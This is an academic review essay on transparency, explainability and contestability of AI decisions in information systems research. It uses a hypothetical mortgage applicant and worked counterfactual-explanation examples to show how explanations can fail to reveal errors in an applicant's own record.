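# Transparency and explainability of AI decisions in information systems research, and whether people can challenge the outcomes

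## What it means to understand an AI decision and to contest it

Information systems research studies how people, organisations and markets use information technology. Banks, employers, online platforms and public agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare decisions about people, and the field examines what those people should be able to find out. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program learns from past records, such as loans repaid or defaulted on, to estimate the same outcome for someone new. The resulting model can be so complex that its developers cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Researchers in explainable AI, or XAI, build methods that supply reasons for such answers. *Explainable artificial intelligence in information systems* (Brasse, Broder and colleagues, 2023) reviews 180 papers on the subject. Much of this work is based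 on the hope that people who understand a decision can challenge it when it is wrong. However, someone refused a mortgage may understand the reason and still be unable to get the decision changed.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a first-time buyer called Aisha whose bank's automated system turns her down because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. She may owe too much, or the ratio may be wrong because a clerk mistyped a figure, the bank uses the wrong formula, or its record of her debts is out of date. Suppose, for illustration, that the bank's limit is 40% and her file shows 46%, but the true figure is 34% because she paid off a car loan in the spring and the bank never updated its record.

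To understand the refusal, Aisha needs a reason, which could be one line in a letter. To improve her next application, she needs to know which change she can make that would bring approval. To get this refusal overturned, she needs to see the 46% in her file, have proof that the car loan is gone, and reach someone at the bank with the authority to review and reverse the decision. A letter that gives only the reason could harm her, because she might spend a year paying down her other debts to fix a problem that exists only in the bank's records.

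Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that explanations should help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change for a better result. They argued that counterfactual explanations could serve all three aims, but later writers have treated these aims separately.

### Recourse, contestability and justification

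Recourse is the ability to get a better decision in future by changing one's own circumstances, and it assumes the past decision was correct. Contestability is the ability to dispute a past decision and have it reviewed and, if wrong, changed. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish the two by what a rejected loan applicant believes. If she seeks recourse, she accepts that she would not have repaid the loan and wants to change both that fact and the bank's decision. If she contests the decision, she maintains that she would have repaid and wants the bank to correct its decision accordingly.

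Recourse and contesting also put the applicant in different relations to the bank. Huang and Grote describe recourse as cooperative, because she trusts the decision and the bank tells her how to do better. Contesting is adversarial, because exposing an error may damage trust in the bank or make it liable, which gives the bank some reason to hide the error. Advice on recourse also has to concern things people can change, such as savings, while a complaint of discrimination usually concerns things they cannot easily change, such as race or age. The same explanation will therefore seldom serve both purposes.

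Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for the evidence Aisha has to provide. Under a triggering standard, it must be good enough to start a review, and under an overturn standard, it must be good enough to reverse the refusal. They adopt the triggering standard, which is lower, and define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The definition above is wider because it also requires the review and the correction. It seems better for judging real cases, because information doesn't help Aisha if nobody has to read her complaint.

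Administrative law, through which citizens challenge government decisions, has long treated explanation as only one part of contesting a decision. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) lists what the Australian system offers: notice of the decision and of how to seek review, a statement of reasons on request, one or more reviewing bodies, and a remedy. An AI explanation is at best a substitute for the statement of reasons. Contestation also fails when the other parts are in place but the reasons are missing. In Houston, a school district used EVAAS, a statistical system that predicts pupils' academic growth, to evaluate teachers and in some cases to end their contracts. Twelve teachers and their union went to court. According to Lyons and colleagues, they successfully argued that they had too little information to challenge the terminations meaningfully, because the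 company behind EVAAS would not release its code or method. European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, but their ability to use it still depends on what they can learn and who reviews the case.

Whether the bank should be using this system at all is a separate question from Aisha's, though the two are easy to confuse. Huang and Grote call this justification. It concerns the model as a whole and everyone it may be used to assess, so the evidence for it is a track record, tests across different groups of applicants, and the legitimacy of the rules. The developers and the deciding organisation (the bank, platform, court or agency that answers for the decision) have to produce that evidence, with the help of experts, whereas an applicant contesting a single decision has to find the error herself. A model that is right 95% of the time may be well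 worth using and still be wrong about Aisha.

The distinction is less clear when an applicant objects to the rule itself. A bank that refuses everyone below some probability of repayment knows that it will turn away people who would have repaid, and Freiesleben and colleagues treat the choice of that threshold as an ethical decision. Aisha is contesting her own refusal if she says that her ratio is 34%, but an objection that the 40% limit is too strict concerns every applicant. Some authors extend contestability to cover both complaints, although settling them would require different evidence from different people.

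### Opacity, transparency, explainability, interpretability

People often call a system a "black box" without saying whether the cause lies in the system, its owner or the reader. *Special Issue Editor's Comments* (Berente, Gu and colleagues, 2021), an editorial in *MIS Quarterly*, one of the field's main journals, separates four ideas, which Brasse and colleagues summarise as follows. Opacity is the complexity of a system that keeps people from following how it reaches its results. Explainability is the system's capacity to be understood by at least some people, at least to some extent. Transparency is the owner's willingness to disclose the system or parts of it. Interpretability depends on the reader. A decision tree sorts cases through a chain of simple questions, but one with a few hundred branches may be clear to a data scientist and not to Aisha.

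These distinctions help identify what has gone wrong. A system that compares one ratio with one limit is hardly opaque. If Aisha's bank uses such a system but tells her nothing about it, she lacks transparency, and explainable AI techniques will not provide it. A different bank might publish every parameter of a large neural network without helping her understand its decisions. In Houston, the owner's trade secrets blocked the teachers before they reached any difficult mathematics.

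Most firms keep their algorithms secret and cite the danger that users will game them, according to *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, a theoretical study of how transparency affects firms and the people they assess. In the study's model, however, the firm itself gains from disclosure under a broad set of conditions, so the risk of gaming does not always justify secrecy.

Researchers don't agree on how to use the terms "transparent" and "interpretable". Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that some machine learning papers call a model transparent when people can understand how it works, regardless of what its owner discloses. In information systems research, Meske, Bunde and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system as interpretable when people can understand it without added explanation, which ties interpretability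 more to the system and less to the reader.

A deeper disagreement concerns opacity. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys in holding that a system is opaque only to a particular person who lacks particular knowledge. The bank's rule gives this view some support, since the credit staff understand it and Aisha does not. The four-way scheme can describe the same situation as low opacity combined with poor transparency, and it has the practical advantage of identifying who could do something about it.

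Some authors also include in their definition of transparency the requirement that people can understand and contest the outcome. This is a worthy ideal, but it is awkward as a definition because if disclosure counts as transparency only when people can contest the result, researchers can't ask whether disclosure helps them do so. A narrower definition, the extent to which the owner discloses how a system works and decides, lets researchers ask that question.

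### What the applicant would read

Explanations differ first in scope. A global explanation describes how the whole model works, while a local one gives the grounds for a single result. In Brasse and colleagues' example of credit lines, a global explanation lists the criteria that matter most across all decisions, and a local one lists the criteria behind one approval or denial. A global explanation in Aisha's letter might read, "In mortgage decisions our system gives most weight to the debt-to-income ratio, followed by payment history and the size of the deposit." This would tell her something about the bank's policy but nothing about the 46%.

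The other kinds of explanation that matter most here are usually local. Feature attribution shows how much each input (a "feature") pushed the result up or down. Aisha would read, "Your debt-to-income ratio of 46% counted most strongly against you, while your eight years with the same employer counted in your favour." She can catch the error only because this sentence includes the figure. From many attributions, she would learn only that the ratio weighed heavily, and she would probably believe it.

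A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision: "If your debt-to-income ratio had been below 40%, we would have approved your application." Wachter and colleagues favoured this form partly because it describes how the result depends on facts about the applicant, so a bank can give it without explaining the model's internal logic. The explanation can be accurate about the model even when the applicant's record is wrong. It also doesn't tell the applicant how to make the change, and changing one input can affect others. An applicant who emptied her savings to clear a debt, for example, would improve one figure and worsen another.

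Example-based explanations cite similar cases. The letter might read, "Applicants with incomes, debts and deposits close to yours fell behind on their payments within two years." The comparison is easy to understand, but Aisha would find it hard to check because she cannot see the other files. Errors in her own file also affect which applicants she is compared with, and here the bank has matched her with people who have a 46% ratio.

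### The person who decides and the person decided about

In the example so far, the system refused Aisha by itself. In many banks, it would instead send a recommendation to a loan officer. The officer is an advised decision maker, someone who makes a decision after receiving an AI recommendation. Aisha is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. Both may get an explanation, even the same one, but they want it for different purposes. According to Meske and colleagues, people who use a system compare its reasoning with their own to judge whether it is valid, while people affected by it may want to judge whether the decision was fair.

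The vocabulary makes this difference hard to see. Brasse and colleagues put the bank's adviser among the domain experts and its customer among the "lay users", which also include anyone who explores credit options with an AI agent. "Contestability" has also had two meanings. Lyons and colleagues point out that designers have used the word for systems that let experts question and correct a model as they work, and they prefer "contestation" for an appeal by the person affected. The definition of contestability given earlier covers only the person affected.

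Experiments on loan officers mainly test for appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If an explanation helps an officer spot a bad recommendation, the officer can reject it immediately. Aisha has to persuade someone else after the fact, and that person may have an interest in leaving things as they are. Still, an explanation that fails a trained officer may help a layperson. The officer has no way of knowing that the car loan is gone, but Aisha would notice the error at once. On the other hand, the officer might notice an oddly weighted payment history that would mean nothing to her.

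People also change their behaviour when they know how a system judges them. *From Opacity to Transparency*, on the use of AI to evaluate people, raises the possibility that openness might reduce job interviewees' stress but also tempt them to manage the impression they make. A loan officer reading a recommendation about someone else has no such temptation. When an officer makes the final decision, Aisha has more to find out, as Huang and Grote observe, because she also needs to know how the officer used the recommendation. The officer may have misused a sound prediction or compensated for a poor one.

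### Three questions for any disputed decision

The information given to the person affected by an AI decision includes the reasons for it, any data she was shown, and whether she was told that a machine was involved and how to ask for a review. Only information that reached her counts, so an explanation shown only to the loan officer is excluded.

She might have been able to use it to plan a better application or to show that something was wrong with this one, or it might have helped with neither. It also matters whether she had somewhere to send a complaint and whether whoever received it had the power to act.

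Whether a wrong decision was changed is the hardest question to answer, because somebody first has to establish that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues formally define such errors, but a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Aisha's case is easier than most, since a receipt for the car loan would prove the mistake in her record. The bank would still have to run her application again with the right figure before anyone knew whether she would get the mortgage.

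## How information systems research defines and measures transparency

Information systems researchers studied explanations for decades before banks began to use machine learning widely. Their early work was on expert systems, also called knowledge-based systems, which apply rules supplied by human specialists. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to recommend antibiotics. A doctor could type a query to see how the program had reached a conclusion or why it had requested a piece of information. Explanation became a standard feature of these systems after MYCIN, according to Mao (1995), in *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations*. Designers could easily produce explanations because the rules were already close to plain language, but they were less sure what an explanation should contain and whether anyone would read it.

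Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed the research on both questions and distinguished explanations by content. For example, Aisha's bank might run an expert system with a 40% limit on the debt-to-income ratio. A trace explanation lists the steps that led to the result: "Your ratio is 46%, the limit is 40%, so we have refused the application." A justification gives the reason for the rule, perhaps that borrowers above 40% have too little to spare when interest rates rise. A control or strategic explanation describes how the system proceeds, such as checking affordability before payment history. A terminological explanation defines a term; for instance, the ratio is monthly debt payments divided by monthly income before tax.

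The trace would help Aisha most, because it shows her the wrong figure. The definition would help her if the bank had used the wrong formula. She would need the justification only to argue that the limit was too strict, and the order of the checks would hardly help her.

Gregor and Benbasat concluded that users want an explanation when something looks wrong to them, when they want to learn, or when they need specific knowledge to take part in solving the problem. But users will not go to much trouble to get one, so designers should display explanations automatically where this does not get in the way, or put them behind hypertext links, and should tailor them to the case at hand.

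A user who notices something wrong is in much the same position as Aisha, who knows that she has paid off her car loan. But Gregor and Benbasat were mainly interested in how an explanation could persuade such a user. They drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a general rule connects the evidence to a claim and further evidence supports the rule. They argued that explanations of this kind should be more persuasive and so increase trust, agreement, satisfaction and acceptance. Toulmin's model also includes rebuttals, which state the circumstances in which a claim fails. Aisha needs a rebuttal, such as "unless our record of your debts is out of date", more than she needs a persuasive explanation.

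Mao's dissertation shows how researchers tested explanations in this period. Twenty-six experienced professionals and 29 accounting students used an expert system to work on a realistic financial analysis problem. Two versions of the system contained the same information, but one presented its explanations as hypertext and the other as ordinary linear text. Mao measured how much participants' decisions improved, how much they trusted the system and how useful they found the explanations, and used computer logs to record which explanations they opened.

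The hypertext group made more accurate decisions. Both professionals and students in that group also asked for more "deep" explanations, which supply the specialist knowledge behind the advice. Both versions contained the same information, so the result supports the view that effort determines whether people use an explanation.

In *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, Reinhard, Li, Peters and colleagues (2026) credit Mao and Benbasat (2001) with the first experimental study of how explanations affect the use of expert systems. Reinhard and colleagues' search went back only to 2000, so it could not have found Mao's earlier experiment. They cite the 2001 study for evidence that prior knowledge affects people's demand for explanations, and for the idea that users weigh the effort of reading an explanation against the better decision it might bring.

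In *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996) proposed studying whether people use explanations, what they learn from them, how they perceive the system, and how well they decide. Gregor later studied explanations outside the laboratory, in a field experiment with 41 users of a working system for personal financial planning. The field's basic measures were therefore designed for people who received a system's advice and could ignore it, and researchers have largely kept those measures while the systems have changed.

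### What the reviews counted

Brasse and colleagues searched 105 journals and 17 conferences in January 2022 and found 1,724 papers. After screening these and searching citations, they had 214 papers. They set aside 34 that were themselves reviews and analysed the other 180. They excluded expert systems because these are already interpretable. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of user studies, objects to this kind of exclusion because older systems such as search engines and phishing reminders also explain things to people.

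According to Brasse and colleagues, researchers build explanations for four purposes: to evaluate a system and find its flaws, to improve it, to justify its decisions, and to learn from patterns it has found in the data. Justification is by far the most common, at 83% of the papers. Here it means accounting for a decision, for example to someone with a legal right to an explanation. Huang and Grote use the word differently, to mean the case for using a model at all.

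Contesting a decision is not among the four purposes. Evaluation is the closest because it involves looking for faults, but Brasse and colleagues describe it as checking the system, for instance for unfair treatment of marginalised groups. A system could pass such a check and still refuse Aisha because of a wrong figure.

The intended readers were domain experts in 62% of the papers and lay users in 33%. Not all lay users are subject to a decision, so probably fewer than a third of the papers concern anyone in Aisha's position. One of the lay-user papers explains a music platform's recommendations. Others involve diabetes patients who use a system to work out their insulin dose, or job candidates who talk to a recruiting chatbot, but only the job candidates resemble her.

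Brasse and colleagues also used statistical clustering to divide the literature into eight research areas. Five of them, with about three-quarters of the papers, develop new ways to generate explanations. The largest has 52 papers on methods that work with any model, and the next has 47 on showing experts, such as doctors, how a particular high-stakes system works. The other three areas contain 22 papers on how explanations affect lay users, 17 on how they affect domain experts, and four on how organisations put explanations into practice.

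Researchers often test new explanation methods without involving people. In 68 papers, they assessed explanations by technical measures alone, such as length or how closely a set of extracted rules matched the model. Another 31 used human participants, often students or online workers doing simplified tasks. Only nine tested explanations with the intended users in a real setting. One of these settings was a telecommunications company looking for fraud and another was a clinic where cancer doctors used a diagnosis system, so the users were again professionals.

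The review by Reinhard and colleagues is closer to the present question because it covers only experiments with end users of explainable AI. At the end of May 2025 they searched 20 leading journals and conferences in information systems and human–computer interaction and got 853 results. They read 155 papers, kept 74, and added 33 by following citations, for a total of 107.

Most of the 107 studies were online experiments. Many used a written scenario or a mock-up of an AI system, which let researchers control how accurate the system appeared to be. In 74 of the studies, participants saw an explanation of why the system had reached its result. Only 14 used counterfactual explanations, which Wachter and colleagues hoped would help people contest decisions.

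A third review, *Theorizing Explanations* (Herz and Klesel, 2026), covers 44 information systems studies with human participants. Herz and Klesel coded whether each explanation was local or global, which outcomes the researchers measured, and which theories they used. Most of the theories were psychological or cognitive, and the researchers made little use of theories about organisations. Brasse and colleagues had also found that the research they reviewed mostly left out the organisational side. This is a serious gap for the study of appeals, because whether a bank corrects a refusal depends on its staff, its procedures and what a reversal would cost it, and theories of how much information a reader can absorb do not cover these factors.

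### How transparency becomes a number

Reinhard and colleagues define transparency as how openly and clearly a system's processes and decisions are presented, and report that researchers measure it by asking users for their impressions. The definition concerns disclosure, but the measure records how the disclosure seemed to users. If transparency means what a system's owner discloses, a researcher could measure it without questioning users, though experiments usually don't. For example, she could list what a bank might reveal to an applicant, such as the inputs, the limit and the applicant's own figures, and check how much of it the bank does reveal.

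Their definition also includes the claim that transparency influences users' trust. This is awkward in the same way as including contestation, because researchers want to find out whether transparency increases trust.

The table shows how often Reinhard and colleagues found five of the main measures. An experiment can count towards more than one row.

| Measure | Invented example from Aisha's bank | Experiments, out of 107 |
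|---|---|---|
| Perceived transparency | "The system made it clear how it reached its decision." (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree) | 27 |
| Understanding of the AI | "Another applicant has a ratio of 39% and is otherwise identical to you. Would the system approve her?" | 19 |
| Trust | "I can rely on this system to make sound lending decisions." (1 to 7) | 51 |
| Acceptance of advice | A loan officer sees 20 recommendations, and the researcher counts how many the officer follows. | 37 |
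| Recognition of errors | Five of the 20 recommendations are wrong, and the researcher counts how many of those the officer rejects. | 7 |

To measure perceived transparency, researchers typically average each participant's answers to a few such statements and compare people who saw an explanation with people who did not. If the averages were 5.2 and 3.8, the explanation would have raised perceived transparency by 1.4 points. According to Reinhard and colleagues, explanations consistently increase perceived transparency. The measure helps designers check whether an explanation came across, but the result is not very surprising, since people who receive reasons are likely to report having received them. Aisha might well give a clearly written letter a 7 even if its main figure was wrong.

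People also tend to believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. Herz and Klesel recommend that researchers make more use of this tendency, known as the "illusion of explanatory depth". People usually discover the illusion when they have to explain the thing themselves, but a questionnaire that only asks whether the decision was clear does not require them to.

A comprehension test avoids part of this problem because its questions have right answers. Some researchers ask participants to predict what the system would do with a new case, as in the table, though some of the 19 experiments on understanding relied on people's own reports. A participant who correctly predicts approval at 39% probably understands that the limit is above 39%. However, Aisha could answer every such question correctly and never suspect that her refusal was a mistake, because the questions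 are about the model and the error is in her file.

People who understand a model can still miss its mistakes. Reinhard and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) in which too much information kept participants from noticing the model's errors, even when they could predict its behaviour.

Trust is the most common of the five measures and the hardest to interpret. Many experiments found that explanations increased trust, while a few found no effect or a decrease. But an increase is desirable only if the system deserves more trust. Brasse and colleagues describe a study by Jussupow and colleagues (2021) of an AI system with a gender bias. Participants who were not very aware of such biases found the system trustworthy when it came with explanations, because it seemed more transparent. A researcher who looked only at the trust scores would have judged the explanations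 a success. The same explanations could make someone the system had treated unfairly less likely to suspect a problem and complain.

Acceptance of advice has the advantage of being behaviour. When the decision is a yes or no, researchers can count how often a participant follows the recommendation. When it is a number, they often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

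Suppose a loan officer first estimates an applicant's risk of default at 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40%, and settles on 35%. The officer has moved 15 of the 20 percentage points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean the officer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean the officer adopted it completely.

Neither number shows whether following the advice was wise. Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 applications and an officer follows its advice on 80. If the officer follows all 80 good recommendations and rejects the 20 bad ones, every decision is correct. If the officer follows 60 good recommendations and all 20 bad ones, only 60 decisions are correct, though the acceptance rate is still 80%. Some researchers therefore count agreement with right and wrong advice separately, as a test of appropriate reliance requires. Others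 measure task performance directly, as in 35 of the 107 experiments. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines results of this kind in a meta-analysis.

Advice acceptance also has no clear equivalent for Aisha, because she received a decision rather than advice. She can accept it only in the sense of not complaining, which she might do because she finds the refusal fair or because she doesn't know where to send a complaint.

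### Looking for appeals in the coding tables

Reinhard and colleagues publish the full list of codes they used to classify the 107 experiments, and none is for a complaint, an appeal, a review or a reversed decision. Their framework could include such a code, since it runs from the explanation through people's perceptions and responses to the real-world consequences. But the consequences they found researchers measuring were how well people did a task, how long they took and how much they engaged with the system.

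The code "second chance" probably refers to people's willingness to give the AI another chance, not to an applicant getting one. It has no definition, but it is listed among miscellaneous perceptions of the AI, next to curiosity and social competence.

Error recognition is the closest established measure, though only seven experiments used it. Reinhard and colleagues point to experiments in which explanations made people worse at finding errors even as their overall performance improved, although another experiment found that counterfactual explanations helped people identify wrong advice. An overall improvement can therefore hide the cases that matter for a dispute. Relying on this measure also assumes that anyone who notices an error can correct it, but a loan officer can do so and Aisha cannot.

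An experiment that Reinhard and colleagues discuss under engagement comes closer to showing a changed outcome. Weller and colleagues (2025) found that factual explanations, which give the reasons for the system's result, were associated with more beneficial overruling of the AI by its users. This improved the outcome, but the users who did it were again already in charge of the decision.

Researchers may have studied a topic even if it has no code. The sample includes an experiment by Yurrita and colleagues (2023) that varied whether people could contest a decision. Reinhard and colleagues discuss it mainly for its results on fairness, which appears in nine of the 107 experiments. Researchers have used fairness scales with people in the position of refused applicants, but a person can rate a decision as unfair without doing anything about it.

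Brasse and colleagues mention contestation when they describe the European Union's AI legislation, then still a proposal. They explain that it requires human oversight in areas such as recruitment and credit so that someone can "interpret and contest" the system's output. That person works for or with the deciding organisation, and the requirement gives the applicant no way to appeal. This is contestability in the designers' sense that Lyons and colleagues noted.

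The gap is clearest under the broad definition of transparency, which requires that people be able to understand an outcome and contest it. To find out whether Aisha's bank met that standard, a researcher would have to follow her complaint from the refusal letter to the final decision. Ratings of clarity and trust cover little of this, and a bank could score well on every measure in the table without having anyone to answer complaints. Researchers who adopt the broad definition therefore cannot support a claim of transparency with the usual scales, because those scales don't measure whether people can contest an outcome.

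### What a single session can measure

These researchers have good reasons for using experiments. A participant can read an explanation and answer questions in half an hour, whereas a complaint to a bank may take weeks, and its outcome may depend on who handles it. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between two groups to the explanations they saw. Among real customers, those who received fuller explanations might differ in other ways, such as having larger loans or more patient advisers. Complaint records also leave out everyone who gave up.

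Experiments also let researchers know which decisions are wrong, because they can use past loans with known outcomes or build a mistake into the materials. A bank, by contrast, doesn't know whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Mock-ups may look artificial, but they let researchers change the explanation while keeping the system's accuracy constant.

The more ambitious defence is that people have to understand a decision before they can challenge it, so researchers are right to study understanding first. The case of the Houston teachers supports this. But what people need to understand depends on the mistake, and the mistake in Aisha's case is in her file. Most of the questions researchers use to measure understanding test knowledge of the model, so a good score may be weak evidence that she could make her case.

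The defence also works less well for trust and acceptance, because people need neither to challenge a decision. A person who trusts the bank completely has less reason to check its figures. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) note that people hope explanations will enhance trust, support adoption and satisfy regulators. They then ask what makes an explanation good. More trust may be part of the answer for a bank that wants its staff to use a reliable system, but an applicant with a mistake in her file would need a different answer.

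Researchers could still measure challenges within a single session. They could give each participant a loan file and a refusal, and put an outdated debt in half of the files. Participants could then accept the refusal or pay a small fee to have someone review it, with a reward if the review changed the result. The researchers would need to count the appeals against wrong refusals, the appeals against correct ones, and the decisions that reviewers reversed. If an explanation increased appeals equally for wrong and correct refusals, it would have made people more willing to complain without helping them tell the two apart.

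## A loan refusal explained by a counterfactual: what the explanation can prove

Applicants need a way to find out that a refusal is wrong before researchers can count appeals against wrong refusals. Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactual explanations would help with this, and Huang and Grote describe them as the standard method in machine learning for helping people understand decisions about themselves. The method has an exact definition, so we can work out what such an explanation proves about a refusal.

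### From deleted words to altered applicants

The method entered information systems research through work on classifying text. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (*MIS Quarterly*, 2014), Martens and Provost explained why a system had assigned a document to a category by finding the words whose removal would change the category. If a filter blocks a web page but would let it through without the words "casino" and "bonus", those two words explain the block. Ramon, in *Explaining predictive models*, calls this approach the Evidence Counterfactual. It suits data such as text or browsing records, in which most possible words or actions are absent and the few that are present count as evidence.

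Wachter and colleagues explain a loan refusal by changing values in the applicant's file rather than deleting them, as one might delete words from a text, because every applicant has an income and a blank in its place would be of little use in scoring. They define an explanation as a statement that the applicant received a particular score because certain variables had certain values, and that different values would have produced another score if all other variables had stayed the same. Ideally, the changes are as small as possible, so that the explanation describes what philosophers call the closest possible world in which the applicant gets the loan.

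Wachter and colleagues did not prescribe a single measure of closeness, because they thought the right one depended on the case. They thought several different counterfactuals would often help people more than the single closest one. They wanted organisations to provide counterfactuals after every automated decision, favourable or not, even if a human had played some part in it.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2022), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, return to the idea of removing evidence and extend it to data of any kind. They complain that other researchers, including Wachter and colleagues, mistakenly thought the 2014 method worked only for documents or similar data. In their framework, an explanation is a set of inputs where changing all of them changes the decision, but changing only some of them does not. The second condition makes the set "irreducible" and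 keeps out inputs that contributed nothing.

They give the example of a card payment that a system flags because it was made abroad. If the payment was also to a casino, and the system would not have flagged it without that fact, the casino is a second, separate explanation. In this example, removing the location means replacing it with the cardholder's home country. An earlier conference paper, *Counterfactual Explanations for Data-Driven Decisions* (Fernandez, Provost and Han, 2019), did not prescribe a way of removing an input, so a lender would have to choose its own.

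### The nearest applicant who would get the loan

Suppose that a lender scores applicants by the following rule, with money in thousands of pounds:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 5 × years in job

Approval needs 100 points. The file of an applicant called Ruth shows an income of 40, a debt of 10 and 4 years in her job. She scores 80 − 30 + 20 = 70, so the lender refuses her.

A counterfactual search looks for the file most like hers that would get a different decision:

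choose x′ to minimise distance(x, x′), subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

Here x is Ruth's file and x′ is the altered one. The lender has to define the distance, because a thousand pounds and a year in a job are not comparable. It might divide each change by the typical spread of that input among applicants and add up the results. If the spreads are 20 for income, 5 for debt and 5 for years, the three single changes that would give Ruth her missing 30 points have these costs:

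| Change | Points gained | Change ÷ typical spread | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by 15 | 2 × 15 = 30 | 15 ÷ 20 | 0.75 |
| Debt down by 10 | 3 × 10 = 30 | 10 ÷ 5 | 2 |
| Years in job up by 6 | 5 × 6 = 30 | 6 ÷ 5 | 1.2 |

Under this measure, no combination of changes that would get the loan approved is smaller than raising income alone, so Ruth's letter reads, "Your income was £40,000. If it had been £55,000, we would have approved your loan."

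Suppose that Ruth has no debt, and the £10,000 in her file belongs to another customer with the same name. Her correct score is 80 − 0 + 20 = 100, so the lender should have approved her. The letter still describes the scoring rule accurately. But it doesn't reveal the error, because the income it quotes is correct and the wrong debt is among the "other variables" that the definition holds constant. If Ruth takes the advice, she will look for a job that pays £15,000 more to get a loan she already qualifies for.

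Whether she discovers the error depends on how the lender measures distance. If the typical spread of debt were 15 instead of 5, clearing the debt would be a distance of only 0.67, and the letter would mention a debt that she knows she doesn't have. If the lender didn't scale the changes, it would tell her to stay in her job for six more years, because 6 is the smallest of the three numbers. The lender could also square the scaled changes before adding them, which favours several small changes over one large one. The nearest approved file would then have about £9,800 more income, £900 less debt and an extra year and a half in the job. That letter would mention debt, but only as one of three things to improve.

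None of these measures is the correct one. Huang and Grote doubt that anyone can define "smallest change" in a way that makes sense across contexts. A lender that chooses the measure therefore partly controls what applicants learn, even if it never says anything false.

The 2022 method gives a different answer. Suppose a typical applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 5 and 8 years in the job, and the lender "removes" an input by substituting the typical value. Replacing either Ruth's income or her years in the job raises her score to 90, and replacing her debt raises it to 85, so no single input explains the refusal. Replacing any two raises her score to at least 105, which gets her the loan. She therefore has three explanations: income with debt, income with years, and debt with years. Replacing all three would also get her the loan, but that set is reducible, so it does not count as an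 explanation.

Two of these three explanations mention the debt, which gives Ruth a better chance of spotting the mistake, but she may not receive either of them. Fernández-Loría and colleagues propose ranking explanations by how relevant they are in context, for instance by how easy they are to communicate. A lender could not rank them by whether they contain an error, because it would presumably have corrected the file if it had known about the error.

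### Why a list of important factors is not an explanation of the decision

The main alternative to the counterfactual is feature attribution, which Fernández-Loría and colleagues call importance weights. SHAP, a popular method, estimates how much a model's output changes on average when each input is missing, across many combinations of the other inputs, and gives each input its share of the result. In one example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, the size of the loan adds roughly 2.5 percentage points to an applicant's estimated probability of default.

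Their first objection is that this explains a prediction, whereas the applicant wants to know about a decision. A lender may use the probability of default and the interest rate to calculate its expected profit, and may approve a risky borrower who pays a high rate. An input can therefore strongly affect the prediction without affecting the decision. For example, Ruth's lender might also refuse anyone with less than a year in the job, whatever their score. An applicant with an income of 70, a debt of 10 and six months in the job would score 112.5 and still be refused. Compared with a typical applicant, income adds 40 points to that score, the largest effect of any input, but no change in income would have changed the outcome.

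The second objection applies even to weights that describe the decision itself. An applicant might learn that her income and the size of the loan mattered most, but not whether changing one would be enough, or whether even changing both would fail. Ruth's weights, measured against a typical applicant, are −20 for income, −15 for debt and −20 for years. She cannot tell from this list that changing one of these would not be enough but changing any two would. She could work it out if she also knew that she was 30 points short, but only because this lender's rule adds the points together. She could not work it out this way in a model where the effect of income depends on debt.

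The argument seems right about what explains a decision, and Fernández-Loría and colleagues are fair to the methods they criticise, which were not designed for this purpose. They count it as an advantage that a counterfactual need not mention every input. But this can make a counterfactual less useful to someone with a mistake in her file, even if it is the better explanation. Ruth's counterfactual left out the £10,000 debt, which an attribution listing all three inputs with their recorded values would have shown her.

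Fernández-Loría and colleagues also say that the counterfactual identifies causes only in the narrow sense that anyone with access to the system can change an input and watch the output change. It does not necessarily reveal anything about causes outside the system. Wachter and colleagues make a similar point with astrology. Someone might trust a person more because she is a Capricorn. It would then be true that he would trust her less if she had a different star sign, but this fact about him is no evidence of her character.

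### Errors about the applicant and errors nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues set out formally what an applicant would have to show instead. They compare what the lender did with two standards, both drawn from the lender's own principles.

| Decision | The lender approves if | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | y = 1 | The applicant would in fact repay. |
| Epistemically correct | p(x) > τ | Her true features x make repayment likely enough. |
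| Actual | p̂(x̃) > τ | The lender's model, applied to its recorded features x̃, gives a high enough estimate. |

The threshold τ is the lowest probability of repayment the lender will accept. A refusal is normatively contestable if the applicant would have repaid. It is epistemically contestable if her true features justified approval, meaning the lender should have concluded from the facts that she qualified.

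Suppose that τ is 0.8 and the lender refuses an applicant whose true probability of repayment is 0.7. If the applicant would have repaid, the refusal was normatively wrong but epistemically correct. If the lender refuses another applicant because it estimates her probability at 0.7 when it is really 0.9, the refusal is epistemically wrong, even if she would later have lost her job and defaulted.

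They then define two weaker levels. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the lender would make an epistemically wrong decision about some possible applicant within a small distance of this one. A model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimated probability is wrong for some possible applicant within that distance. Neither gives the applicant strong grounds to challenge the refusal, since most models make mistakes somewhere.

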